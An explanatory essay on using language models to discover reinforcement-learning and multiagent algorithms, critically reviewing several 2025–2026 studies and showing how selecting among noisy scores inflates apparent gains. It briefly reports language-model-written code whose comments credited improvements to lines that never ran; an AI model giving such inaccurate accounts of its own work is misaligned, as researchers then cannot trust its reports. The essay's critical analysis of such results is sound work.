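A reinforcement-learning algorithm has several interdependent parts, whereas a preference loss is a single function of a few numbers. The agent being trained also collects its own data, so a bad update leads to bad data and often to more bad updates. Two systems from 2026 searched for such algorithms. One asked language models to invent an algorithm without any of the standard mechanisms, while the other started from working implementations and edited their parts.

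### Policies, returns and critics

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that an agent takes action a in situation s, usually called a state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, the discounted sum of rewards

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that receives rewards of 0, 0 and 10 has a return of 8.1.

The full return is available only at the end of an episode, and it varies a lot because it depends on everything the agent does later. Most algorithms therefore learn a value estimate, which is either V(s), the expected return from state s, or the Q(s, a) that DQNReg also uses, which takes the first action as given. Bootstrapping means training one estimate on another. The target for V(s_t) is then

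r_t + γ V(s_{t+1})

In the example, the true value of the second state is 9. If the current estimate is 8, the bootstrapped target for the first state is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, not 8.1. The agent can compute this target after a single step, but the target contains the error in V. The temporal-difference loss uses this kind of target.

An actor-critic algorithm trains a policy (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic) together. The critic supplies the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an actor-critic algorithm that limits how far one update can move the policy. Soft actor-critic (SAC) learns from stored experience and rewards the policy for staying somewhat random. It also trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to counter overestimation. The deep Q-network (DQN) has no actor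 and takes the action with the highest Q.

### A search that forbids the standard mechanisms

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) had language models write complete update rules. The template fixed the policy network, the optimizer and the number of environment steps, but left the rest of the learning logic open. The prompts ruled out actor-critic methods, temporal-difference errors and bootstrapped targets in the hope of finding less familiar algorithms. The initial prompt also ruled out cross-entropy methods and imitation learning.

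The system keeps several islands of candidates and creates new ones with two operators:

- Macro mutation (probability 0.65) rewrites exactly one major mechanism of a candidate. The language model sees the training metrics and any errors, and it has to justify the change from them. Sygkounas and colleagues dropped smaller edits because the flaws of early candidates were structural.
- Crossover (probability 0.35) merges two parents into one algorithm. The system favours a first parent with high fitness. It picks the second by α·F + (1 − α)·d, where F is fitness and d is the share of characters that would have to change to turn one parent's loss code into the other's. The distance term discourages crosses between near-copies.

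A new candidate enters its island if its fitness is at least the island's average, and it then replaces the worst member.

The system trains each candidate on five simulated control tasks with five seeds each, for a total of 25 training runs. It records the highest evaluation return reached during each run, averages these maxima over the seeds, rescales the results to lie between 0 and 1, and averages them over the tasks to get the candidate's fitness. A search lasted 10 generations, with 24 new candidates per island in each generation. One generation took about 30 hours on four A100 processors, so a whole search took about 12 days.

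Sygkounas and colleagues ran the search twice with GPT-5.2 and twice with Claude 4.5 Opus. The best final fitness was 0.65 to 0.69 with GPT-5.2 and 0.37 to 0.47 with Claude. They analysed only the winning algorithms from the two GPT-5.2 runs. The difference between the models is much larger than the difference between runs of the same model, though two runs each is a small sample.

They also tested the parent-selection rule. Fitness reached about 0.50 with α = 0 and 0.56 with α = 1, both below the runs with α = 0.5. They describe α = 1 as full structural regularization, but in the formula it removes the distance term. Under either reading, combining the two criteria worked better than using one alone.

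### The two winning algorithms

Both winners learn a model of the environment and use it to plan a few steps ahead. The first, CG-FPD, turns its plans into training examples for the policy:

1. A learned model predicts the next internal state, the reward and the chance that the episode ends, given the current internal state and an action.
2. The algorithm samples a set of short action sequences near what the policy would do now and runs each through the model.
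3. Each sequence i gets a score S_i, which rises with predicted reward and survival and falls when the predicted states are inconsistent.
4. A few rounds of the cross-entropy method move the sampling toward high-scoring sequences.
5. The algorithm averages the first actions of the sequences with weights proportional to exp(S_i/τ), where τ is a temperature, and trains the policy to output this average.

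Suppose τ = 1 and two sequences score 2 and 1, with first actions of 0.5 and −0.5, respectively. The weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so the policy's target is 0.23. Discarding everything after the first action limits the effect of model errors, which grow with each predicted step. With discrete actions, the target is a set of probabilities.

CG-FPD uses two methods that the initial prompt prohibited. It explicitly uses the cross-entropy method, and it trains a policy to copy a planner, which is a form of imitation. The later mutation and crossover prompts did not repeat these prohibitions, which may be why the algorithm includes both methods.

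The second winner, DF-CWP-CP, has no separate teacher. It runs the policy through a differentiable model of the environment and adjusts the policy's parameters directly to improve the predicted outcome. Each imagined step k contributes

o_k = c_k (r̂ − λ_d d̂) − λ_r (1 − c_k)

where r̂ is the predicted reward, d̂ is the predicted chance that the episode ends and c_k is the model's confidence in its own predictions, between 0 and 1. The λ terms are weights. Low confidence shrinks the first term and adds a penalty, so the policy gains little from situations that the model understands poorly. A further term favours actions that make a noticeable difference to the predicted outcome, which gives the policy something to learn from when rewards are rare.

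### Results on ten tasks

The final test added five tasks that the search had not used. The table gives mean returns over five seeds, where higher is better. The fourth column shows DQN for tasks with discrete actions and SAC for tasks with continuous actions.

| Task | In the search | PPO | DQN or SAC | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | yes | 500 | 500 (DQN) | 500 | 500 |
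| LunarLander | yes | 246.6 ± 30.9 | 250.1 ± 4.1 (DQN) | 241.2 ± 11.0 | 260.6 ± 19.1 |
| MountainCar | yes | −128.1 ± 44.6 | −147.8 ± 40.4 (DQN) | −105.8 ± 10.5 | −108.7 ± 7.3 |
| Acrobot | yes | −63.5 ± 0.8 | −61.9 ± 0.1 (DQN) | −90.6 ± 5.9 | −78.7 ± 8.7 |
| HalfCheetah | yes | 1,579 ± 644 | 4,989 ± 2,668 (SAC) | 2,408 ± 312 | 2,104 ± 247 |
| Reacher | no | −3.15 ± 0.14 | −2.05 ± 0.19 (SAC) | −2.67 ± 0.15 | −5.43 ± 0.44 |
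| Swimmer | no | 95.0 ± 29.2 | 87.8 ± 23.5 (SAC) | 247.5 ± 35.5 | 219.8 ± 32.3 |
| Inverted Pendulum | no | 1,000 | 1,000 (SAC) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d | no | 3,163 ± 397 | 4,595 ± 252 (SAC) | 1,604 ± 147 | 1,298 ± 63 |
| Pusher | no | −25.5 ± 0.3 | −25.5 ± 0.3 (SAC) | −27.2 ± 0.9 | −39.9 ± 0.9 |

Compared with PPO, each evolved algorithm had a higher mean on four tasks, a lower mean on four and the same mean on two. Compared with SAC on the six continuous tasks, each scored higher on Swimmer, the same on Inverted Pendulum and lower on the other four. On Walker2d, CG-FPD got about a third of SAC's return. The PPO and SAC entries for Pusher are identical, including their errors, which may be a copying mistake.

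These figures are also close to a best case for the evolved algorithms. After the search, a language model read each winning algorithm's code and proposed a range for every internal constant, and a sweep tried random values within those ranges. Sygkounas and colleagues report the best result for each task after this tuning, apparently including the five tasks outside the search. They describe no such sweep for PPO or SAC.

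The table also uses the best checkpoint from each training run, including those of PPO and SAC, retested over 100 episodes. Retesting removes some of the luck in picking a checkpoint, but using the best one still favors unstable algorithms. The returns of both evolved algorithms often rose and then fell before training ended, so the policy at the end of training would often be worse than the table suggests.

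In one experiment, Sygkounas and colleagues added a forbidden mechanism, a bootstrapped value estimate, to CG-FPD's planner as a bonus for plans that ended in a promising state. Peak return fell on all three tasks they list (from 241 to 195 on LunarLander, for instance), while variation between seeds shrank. The ban on bootstrapping therefore probably did not hold CG-FPD back, although an algorithm designed around such an estimate from the start might have used it better.

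### Editing the parts of SAC, PPO and DQN

Li and colleagues' RLDiscover system keeps the standard algorithms and divides each into five components: the encoding of the observed state, the critic's target, the critic's loss, the policy's loss, and an exploration bonus that modifies the reward. A search has two phases and can test 240 candidate programs.

In the first phase, each batch of ten candidates changes a single component. A bandit rule, named after the problem of choosing between slot machines, picks the component k with the highest value of

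r̄_k + c_t √(ln t / n_k), with c_t = √2 / √(1 + t/5)

Here r̄_k is the average relative improvement from component k so far, n_k is the number of batches spent on it and t is the total number of batches. The second term raises the scores of components that have had few batches. After ten batches, a component with an average gain of 10% over four batches scores 0.72, and one with a gain of 2% in its only batch scores 1.26, so the second component gets the next batch. The second term stays large throughout a full search, which has only about 24 batches, so the rule shifts batches only slightly towards components with higher average gains unless one produces very large gains.

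The search freezes a component after several batches with gains below 2%. It then merges the best version of each component into one program and keeps a replacement only if the score does not fall. In the second phase, the language model can change any combination of components. Its prompt includes short notes on what distinguished earlier winners.

Fully training every candidate would take about 1,330 GPU-hours per search on the locomotion tasks, so RLDiscover evaluates candidates in three stages, which takes about 87 GPU-hours.

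| Stage | Training steps | Seeds | Candidates | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 50,000 | 1 | 230 | 37 |
| L1 | 200,000 | 2 | about 18 | 21 |
| L2 | 1,000,000 | 3 | 5 | 29 |

The best candidate of each round moves from L0 to L1. So does any other candidate whose L0 score beats that of the current L1 leader, up to a quota of 30. The five best at L1 go on to L2. An algorithm that learns slowly at first but ends well may therefore never get past 50,000 steps, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation.

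### The gains and the baselines

The evolved programs improved on their starting points in all 26 task–algorithm pairs. The median gain was 39.8% over 17 tasks for SAC, 83.6% over five tasks for PPO and 32.1% over four tasks for DQN. Li and colleagues retrained the nine PPO and DQN winners before reporting them. Seven scored lower than they had during selection, as expected after picking the highest of several noisy scores.

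The largest gains are the least reliable. On a simulated pushing task, the mean return rose 363-fold, from 5 to 1,825, but the returns for the three random seeds were 240, 4,459 and 776. On a peg-insertion task, two seeds succeeded and the third scored only 2.7. Li and colleagues caution that in such cases the search found an algorithm that trains successfully only some of the time.

The programs for these manipulation tasks also contain knowledge about the task. All five winning programs converted the raw observations into features such as distances and added rewards for progress, such as moving closer to the object. Part of the gain therefore comes from task-specific reward design, as in Eureka.

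The more serious doubt concerns the baselines. Li and colleagues had started from their own version of SAC, so they repeated the search on nine locomotion tasks from stronger open-source code, with the same network size and settings. The median gain on those tasks fell from 20.1% with the weaker starting code to 2.6%. The 39.8% figure covers all 17 tasks, so comparing it with 2.6% somewhat overstates the drop.

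| Task | Own SAC → evolved | Gain | Open-source SAC → evolved | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run | 302 → 647 | 114.0% | 713 → 856 | 20.0% |
| Walker walk | 680 → 971 | 42.9% | 968 → 973 | 0.5% |
| Walker run | 488 → 586 | 20.1% | 753 → 773 | 2.6% |
| Quadruped walk | 932 → 940 | 0.9% | 925 → 941 | 1.7% |
| HalfCheetah | 5,094 → 9,054 | 77.7% | 11,002 → 11,065 | 0.6% |
| Hopper | 2,475 → 2,781 | 12.4% | 2,361 → 2,833 | 20.0% |
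| Walker2d | 3,883 → 5,430 | 39.8% | 4,672 → 4,690 | 0.4% |
| Ant | 3,733 → 3,786 | 1.4% | 4,075 → 5,189 | 27.3% |
| Humanoid | 4,999 → 5,281 | 5.6% | 5,166 → 5,644 | 9.3% |

On four of the nine tasks, the program evolved from the weaker code scored lower than the open-source version did before any search. The clearest case is HalfCheetah, where the evolved program scored 9,054 and the original open-source version scored 11,002.

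Li and colleagues reply that the search improved the stronger code on all nine tasks, by 20% or more on three, and that a better starting point leaves less room for improvement. They also report that the average gap between the two implementations shrank from 23.4% to 13.1% after evolution, and that the search arrived at the same main changes from both starting points. These points have some force, but six of the nine gains are smaller than the combined spread between seeds, and of the three gains of 20% or more, only the one on Ant exceeds that spread. The narrowing also has a simpler explanation on some tasks. Walker walk has a maximum score of 1,000, so two implementations that both approach it will score close together whatever the search found.

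There is no equivalent check for PPO and DQN, and the DQN baseline looks especially weak. The ordinary DQN that Sygkounas and colleagues trained outscored RLDiscover's evolved DQN on CartPole (500 to 451), LunarLander (250 to 175) and Acrobot (−62 to −87). Some of the difference arises because Sygkounas and colleagues' scores come from best checkpoints, while RLDiscover's come from the end of training. For SAC, however, Sygkounas and colleagues report the lower score. Their 4,989 on HalfCheetah is less than half of what the open-source version achieved.

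### What the searches kept finding

The most consistent change was to the critic's loss. In 16 of the 17 SAC winners, all five PPO winners and three of the four DQN winners, a robust loss replaced squared error. The best-known robust loss is the Huber loss, which for an error e and a threshold δ is

½e² if |e| ≤ δ, and δ(|e| − ½δ) otherwise

With δ = 1, an error of 10 gives a loss of 9.5, compared with 50 for half the squared error, and a gradient of size 1 instead of 10. This helps because bootstrapped targets are often badly wrong early in training, and a few large errors can otherwise dominate the update. Nine of the SAC winners also adjusted the threshold to the recent size of the errors.

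The Huber loss is an old idea, and Li and colleagues note that the 2015 version of DQN already used it. Their own DQN baseline used squared error, so the search partly restored a feature of the 2015 version.

The second common find, in 12 of the 17 SAC winners, is annealed Q-blending. Standard SAC uses the lower of its two critics' estimates. The evolved programs blend the minimum with the mean (or sometimes the maximum) and change the proportions during training. For locomotion, they usually started with a more optimistic blend and moved toward the minimum. For manipulation and driving, they usually did the reverse. Some schedules also return to the ordinary minimum by the end of training. Li and colleagues offer a reason for each direction, but because opposite schedules both work, it is hard to be confident in either explanation.

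A third change, in 11 of the 17, compresses observations with sign(x)·log(1 + |x|), so that a value of 100 becomes about 4.6. The DreamerV3 system used the same transformation earlier.

Li and colleagues read the winning code line by line and found several changes that did nothing. The comments in three of the four DQN winners described a new way of combining two critics as the main improvement, but this DQN has only one critic and never ran those lines. The adaptive discount advertised in the LunarLander winner never ran either. One PPO winner reversed the sign of the entropy term, penalizing randomness where the standard algorithm rewards it, and still beat the baseline by 83.6%. As in the DiscoPOP log, the language model's account of why a candidate works is poor evidence of what the code does.

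### Transfer and ablations

To see whether the programs were specific to their tasks, Li and colleagues took four SAC winners and trained agents with each on all nine locomotion tasks. The Humanoid and Walker walk programs each improved on the baseline on seven of the eight tasks they had not come from, the Quadruped program on six, and the Walker2d program on only two. The Walker2d program relied on fixed step counts, for instance to decide when to change a setting, while the programs that transferred better used the fraction of training completed. Li and colleagues later replaced the Walker2d program with a better one but did not test whether it transferred.

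All these comparisons are with the weaker SAC implementation. The Humanoid program raised the HalfCheetah score by 0.141, on a scale where 1 is a return of 15,000. This brought the return to about 7,200, still far below the open-source baseline. The transfer test is good evidence that the changes repair a common weakness in the weaker implementation, but it does not show whether they improve a well-made one.

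The ablations removed parts of the search. Each setting had three independent searches on eight task–algorithm pairs, and the scores use the same normalized scale.

| Search | Four SAC tasks | All eight pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.784 | 0.731 |
| Rewriting the whole program each time | 0.762 | 0.687 |
| No single-component phase | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| L0 evaluation only | 0.728 | 0.687 |
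| L1 evaluation only | 0.691 | 0.694 |
| L2 evaluation only | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| SAC without any search | 0.506 | |

The full method has the highest average in both columns, but none of the differences over the eight pairs is statistically significant (p-values range from 0.195 to 0.383). The last three searches also lacked the components and the first phase, so their scores do not isolate the effect of staged evaluation. Li and colleagues claim an advantage for staged evaluation only with SAC. On both PPO tasks, the search that trained every candidate in full did better.

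Even the worst search variant achieved two thirds of the full method's improvement over plain SAC, and the L2-only search did about as well with only 13 candidates. A language model apparently needs very few attempts to improve this SAC implementation, which again suggests that the implementation had obvious weaknesses.

### Rules that are networks

DiscoRL, the update rule that Oh, Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, is stored in a neural network's weights, so it cannot be read as code. Its 2020 predecessor, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), is another example of such a rule. LPG's network processes a stretch of the agent's experience backwards, including the rewards, the probabilities of the chosen actions and a vector of predictions that the agent makes about each state. It then outputs how the policy and the predictions should change. The meaning of the predictions is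 not set in advance, so the search can in principle find its own substitute for a value estimate.

Li and colleagues could read their programs line by line, but a reversed sign or a dependence on one task's reward scale would be very hard to find among LPG's roughly 200,000 parameters.

In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches directly. Where possible, they had OpenAI's o3-mini write code to replace several learned parts of reinforcement-learning algorithms, using the search loop from DiscoPOP.

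| Learned part | Starting code | Language model's result against the network |
|---|---|---|
| LPO, a penalty on large policy changes | PPO's penalty | worse on the training tasks, better on new ones |
| Simple optimizer with 8 inputs | gradient descent | much better on both |
| OPEN, an optimizer with 20 inputs | gradient descent | failed badly |
| OPEN with a memory | Adam, a standard optimizer | better on new tasks, and nearly identical to Adam |
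| LPG | none available | not possible |

The language model did well when the inputs were few and familiar. With 20 inputs, many of its programs crashed and it could not make good use of the extra information. Where it generalized better than the network, it probably did so because its code stayed close to an established algorithm that already works on many tasks. It also had an advantage in the optimizer tests, because Goldie and colleagues had tuned the starting code's learning rate separately for every environment, including the test ones.

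Each search was run only once, and o3-mini is no longer a strong model, so repeated runs or a stronger model might not fail with 20 inputs. The LPG result is harder to dismiss, because the search needed a working program to start from and no published algorithm used a prediction vector like LPG's. Numerical training could reach this kind of rule from scratch.

Goldie and colleagues also tried to convert learned networks into formulas automatically. Except for LPO, this mostly failed, and the formulas it did produce contained so many constants that they were hard to read.

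### Algorithms for games with hidden information

In all these experiments, differences between seeds make it hard to tell a better algorithm from a lucky one. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by working on small games such as simplified poker. A computer can go through such a game completely and measure how good a strategy is by calculating its exploitability. This is the average amount a player could gain by switching to the best possible response, and it is zero at an equilibrium. The algorithms involve no randomness, so one run per game is enough.

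The first search modified counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). For every action at each decision, CFR keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current strategy. It plays actions in proportion to their positive totals, so totals of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The final answer is the average of the strategies from all iterations. AlphaEvolve, with Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the code, could change how the totals accumulate, how they become a strategy and how the strategies are averaged.

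The search scored candidates on four games. Li, Schultz and colleagues then tested the winner, VAD-CFR, on 14 more. Compared with the established algorithms, it had the lowest exploitability on 15 of the 18 games and was in the top three on the rest.

They also removed its mechanisms one at a time and built a shorter version, WOP-CFR, from the three that mattered most. Their scores are averages of logarithms over the middle half of the games. Converted to ratios, they show how many times higher the exploitability became:

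| Change to VAD-CFR | Training games | Test games |
|---|---|---|
| Without volatility tracking | 7.0 | 1.07 |
| Without boosting of regrets | 9.0 | 1.6 |
| Without prediction of the next regret | 11 million | 8.0 |
| Without separate discounts for positive and negative totals | 16,000 | 12 |
| Without delayed averaging | 180,000 | 101 |
| WOP-CFR | 6.3 | 0.76 |

Volatility tracking, which gave VAD-CFR its name, made a sevenfold difference on the training games used in the search and almost none on the others. WOP-CFR was six times worse than VAD-CFR on the training games but 24% less exploitable on the test games. This clearly shows overfitting in the code itself, since there is no seed noise to explain the difference. The 24% probably slightly overstates the improvement, because results on the test games also helped identify which mechanisms to keep.

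Two of the three remaining mechanisms are less remarkable than they seem. Delayed averaging leaves out the strategies from the first 500 iterations. Every run lasted 1,000 iterations, so this cutoff may simply suit that length, much like the fixed step counts in the Walker2d program. Li, Schultz and colleagues describe the discount on negative totals as extreme, but it shrinks them only slightly faster than Discounted CFR, a 2019 algorithm that halves them at every iteration in its usual setting. The evolved rule multiplies them by t^(−0.1) / (t^(−0.1) + 1) at iteration t, a factor that falls from 0.5 to 0.33 over 1,000 iterations.

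The second search concerned policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that builds a population of strategies by repeatedly adding the best response to a mixture of the existing ones. AlphaEvolve searched for the rule that sets the mixture. The winning rule, SHOR-PSRO, blended two methods on a changing schedule, but removing either the blend or the schedule slightly improved the test results. Li, Schultz and colleagues then wrote a simpler rule, PM-PSRO, which applies regret matching to payoffs measured relative to the population's average. It was about 13% less exploitable than SHOR-PSRO on the test games.

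All of these results come from a single AlphaEvolve run, and both the training and test games include variants of poker, Goofspiel and Liar's Dice. Li, Schultz and colleagues recommend using the language model to propose mechanisms and having people use such ablations to help decide which ones to keep.

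## Telling a real gain from selection noise

The card-game search behind VAD-CFR overfitted even though a computer could score every candidate exactly. In most searches over objectives, scores also vary by chance, because training starts from random values, language-model judges grade inconsistently and test sets are small. A search that picks the highest of many such scores tends to pick a lucky one, so the winner's score overstates its quality.

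### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose that N candidates are all equally good, and that each score is their common quality plus a random error with standard deviation s. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a single score stays below the average plus x·s with probability Φ(x), the area under the normal curve to the left of x. All N scores stay below that line with probability Φ(x)^N. The top score therefore has an even chance of crossing the line when

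Φ(x)^N = ½

For N = 100, this gives Φ(x) = 0.5^(1/100) = 0.9931 and x ≈ 2.46. The mean of the top score is slightly higher, at 2.51, because very lucky scores pull it up.

| Equally good candidates | 3 | 7 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average lead of the winner, in units of s | 0.85 | 1.35 | 1.87 | 2.25 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

If scores vary between runs with standard deviation s, the best of a hundred changes that do nothing will usually look about 2.5s better than average. Testing ten times as many adds only another 0.7s. Averaging four runs per candidate halves the noise, which also halves this false gain.

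Candidates also differ in true quality. If their true qualities have standard deviation t and the measurement noise has standard deviation s, the winner of 100 leads the average by about 2.5·√(s² + t²), and only the fraction t² / (s² + t²) of that lead is real. When t equals s, half of the lead disappears on a re-test, and when t is half of s, four fifths of it does. The search is still useful in both cases because the winner is better than average, but the winner's score overstates how much better.

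Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) observed this shrinkage directly in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. Their searches designed scaffolds (programs that combine several calls to a language model) to answer questions from the AIME mathematics competition, and scored each scaffold on three passes over the 2024 questions. On the 2025 questions, the winning scaffolds lost more than ten percentage points, while a plain majority vote over five or ten answers lost only about five. The noise they measured implies a standard deviation of about two points for a three-pass score, so the best of 50 equally good scaffolds should score four or five points above its true accuracy, which is roughly the size of the extra loss. The winners also scored lower on ten fresh passes over the 2024 questions, a drop that a harder test cannot explain.

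*Feedback Over Form* (2026) gives a smaller example, from a search over pipelines for small code-writing models. The winner of one search run solved 22 of the 25 problems used for scoring and the winner of another solved 21, but the second winner did slightly better on the full set of 164. It solved 106 of those problems in a single pass and averaged 98.2 over five passes.

### The MT-Bench scores again

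DiscoPOP's search tested about 100 losses and ranked them by one MT-Bench score each. Two models trained with the same DPO loss give a rough idea of the noise. Lu and colleagues' own model scored 7.888, while the official release from Hugging Face, whose training recipe they followed, scored 7.810, a gap of 0.078. DBAQL, the best discovered loss, beat the higher of these scores by 0.090. An MT-Bench score is the average of 160 grades, so these gaps amount to about 12 and 14 points summed over all the grades.

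Dividing the gap between the two DPO scores by √2 gives an estimate of 0.055 for s. The best of 100 equally good losses should then score about 0.14 above the average. Adding that to the mean of the two DPO scores, 7.849, gives 7.99, slightly above DBAQL's score of 7.978. The candidates were not all equally good, and several in the published log scored well below DPO. But even if only 20 of them matched DPO, the best of those would score about 7.95 by luck alone.

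One pair of models is a very weak basis for estimating s. The 95% interval for s runs from 0.025 to more than 1, and the two models may differ in software and hardware as well as in their random numbers. The calculation shows that luck alone could explain DBAQL's lead, but it doesn't establish that luck was the cause.

The later tests support the same conclusion. DBAQL scored below DPO on AlpacaEval, with the largest gap in comparisons against the model from before preference training. There, DBAQL won 72.06% (± 1.42) and DPO 78.72% (± 1.26), or 54.40% and 63.34% with length controlled. Across all seven discovered losses, the search score has a rank correlation of −0.25 with this length-controlled win rate and 0.32 with the plain win rate against GPT-4. With only seven losses, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

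The two DPO models also differ on AlpacaEval. Their length-controlled win rates against the starting model were 63.34% (± 0.30) and 59.88% (± 0.41), a gap of 3.46 points between models with the same loss. Retraining evidently adds much more variation than the published errors cover. DiscoPOP's clearest success was a lead of 1.84 points on the same measure.

DiscoPOP may still be better than DPO. It ranked sixth of the seven on the search score, only 0.028 above DPO, so its MT-Bench score is almost no evidence either way. The case for it depends on the later tests, where Lu and colleagues chose among seven losses rather than 100. According to the table, choosing among seven inflates a single noisy score by about 1.35s. The film-review results are harder to attribute to luck, because DiscoPOP stayed ahead at several values of β. The evidence lacks a comparison between several DPO models and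 several DiscoPOP models, with only the seed varying within each group.

### What three seeds can settle

Reinforcement learning has the same problem in a more extreme form. Li and colleagues trained the pick-and-place program with three seeds, and it returned 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9. The average is 965, but none of the runs came near it. This program either learns the task or fails, so the useful measure is the share of runs that succeed. One success in three is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true share between 1% and 91%.

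Suppose the true success rate is one third. Two identical programs run on three seeds each would differ in their number of successes about two times in three, and each extra success would raise a program's average by about 960. RLDiscover's final stage compares five programs on three seeds each. If all five had a true success rate of one third, the best would have two or three successes 78% of the time and would look like a clear improvement on the others.

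Three seeds can be enough when results vary little from seed to seed. On the Hopper task, evolution raised PPO's return from 1,920 (± 290) to 3,526 (± 58). Variation of that size is very unlikely to produce a gap of about 1,600.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small public repository in which a coding agent edits a language-model training script. After each edit, the agent trains a model on one processor for at most five minutes. It keeps the edit if the loss has fallen and discards it otherwise. The loss is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text outside the training data.

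One session that Karpathy published lowered this figure from 0.9979 to 0.9697. The kept changes included halving the batch size, adding a layer, changing the mix of short-range and long-range attention, changing the initial weights and making wider use of weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero. In the chart for an earlier session, the last kept improvement came from changing the random seed from 42 to 137. This improvement is selection noise, because a change of seed offers nothing that could carry over to another model. Karpathy later noted that neither the new seed nor a short learning-rate warm-up that had looked useful before helped in another session.

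He has also said that many of the changes tune existing settings, but he doesn't consider autoresearch to be hyperparameter tuning, because the agent can rewrite any of the code. According to Fortune (2026), critics replied that he had rediscovered part of AutoML, the older practice of automating such experiments. In AutoML, random variation or an evolutionary algorithm usually proposes the changes. An agent that reads papers and forms hypotheses may well propose better ones, but it still needs a sound rule for deciding which to keep.

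freeCodeCamp (2026) reports about 700 experiments and about 20 kept changes for a two-day run. It is worth working out how many changes such a rule would keep if none had any effect. The k-th run beats all earlier ones with probability 1/k, so after the baseline run, 700 useless changes would yield about

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6

apparent improvements. Twenty is well above six, which suggests that something real was happening. But the six is not an upper limit. After each real gain, the next candidates have to beat a new program whose score is often an ordinary draw and not the luckiest of hundreds, so useless changes get through more easily for a while. Counting kept changes can't separate the two kinds, whereas running each kept change again would.

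Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a contest in which agents based on 18 language models had to train a 124-million-parameter model to a validation loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe on eight fixed seeds and reach a mean loss below 3.27859. This rule implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between seeds. With that much variation, a recipe whose true mean loss is 3.28 would pass about once in 1,000 attempts, and an agent that submitted 100 such recipes would have about a 10% chance of at least one false record.

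Applying the same rule to the baseline raised its step count from 3,250 to 3,290. The best agent, which used Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps, against a human record of 2,600. No run produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect found that most of the models produced similar ideas and differed mainly in how they handled noise. Weaker models abandoned whole families of ideas after one unlucky seed, while stronger ones tried borderline changes on three seeds and, after each merge, removed parts that had stopped helping. In 42 runs, the agent discovered that the same recipe gives slightly different losses even on the same seed, because the processors are not fully deterministic. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so comparing two recipes on a shared seed reveals smaller differences without extra compute.

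The ranking of the models also reflects some selection, because for most models Prime Intellect started at least three runs and continued the best one after 24 hours.

### Comparing the search methods themselves

Researchers also select search methods by noisy scores. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) examined harnesses, the rules that determine which earlier programs a search builds on and how it uses its budget. Their baseline always prompts the language model for several modifications of the best program so far. They added features to it one at a time until they had rebuilt two well-known systems, OpenEvolve and the search part of TTT-Discover.

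Gupta and colleagues tested the resulting 30 harnesses with four language models on three mathematical problems, using more than 3.1 million samples in all. They ran each harness five times on each of the 12 combinations of model and problem. They ran the baseline 30 or 100 times per combination to see how good the best of five baseline runs tends to be by luck. They then estimated how often each harness would beat the baseline on at least seven of the 12 combinations.

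The best harness made one small change. 20% of the time, it built on a program drawn at random from the whole history. It won in 91% of the resampled comparisons, with a p-value of 0.023. That would be significant for a single test, but this harness was the best of 30, and correcting for the number of comparisons raised the p-value to 0.678. The complete OpenEvolve-style version won only 3% of the time.

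Gupta and colleagues also tried changing the harness during the search. Their best schedule started 12 runs with different harnesses and cut them to five, then two, then one, on the same total budget as five full runs. It averaged 85.75% across the 12 combinations, compared with 84.35% for the baseline. Every pruning schedule they list beat the baseline on average, so the gain does not depend on choosing the best schedule afterwards. But nearly two thirds of the gain comes from one small model on one geometry problem, and the figures come from resampling stored runs.

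Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. One takes independent samples from the language model and keeps the best. The other puts a random selection of earlier working programs into each new prompt. With a budget of $20 per problem, this second method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems. The researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so this count is also noisy. Changing the human-written formulation of one problem mattered more than any of the methods. Search had improved a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 with the old formulation, and all three methods reached 0.3482 with the new one.

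### Remedies and their costs

A held-out test takes little computing, usually one evaluation per finalist, but it leaves less data to guide the search. Setting aside half of a 30-question competition leaves the search 15 questions and makes its scores about 1.4 times as noisy. For experiments in which a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one, Anthropic set aside two test splits per dataset, one similar to the training data and one from different sources.

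Pelleriti and colleagues show why the extra testing is worthwhile. They took programs that had improved on the public tests of competitive programming problems and scored them again on private tests. Two of the four search systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, and one program lost 1,610 rating points even though its public score had risen. However, a held-out test becomes less reliable once researchers use it to choose among finalists. It also can't detect a lucky training run, because a model that started from favorable random weights will do well on new questions too, even though its loss function didn't cause the improvement.

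Only retraining with new seeds deals with that kind of luck. If s on MT-Bench is 0.055, it would take three runs of each loss to put DBAQL's lead of 0.090 two standard errors above zero, or three hours on the eight processors that Lu and colleagues used. DiscoPOP's lead of 0.028 would take 31 runs of each loss and about 31 hours, compared with about 50 hours for the whole search. In reinforcement learning, estimating the pick-and-place program's success rate to within about ten percentage points would take 22 seeds, or roughly 30 to 70 GPU-hours at the rates Li and colleagues give.

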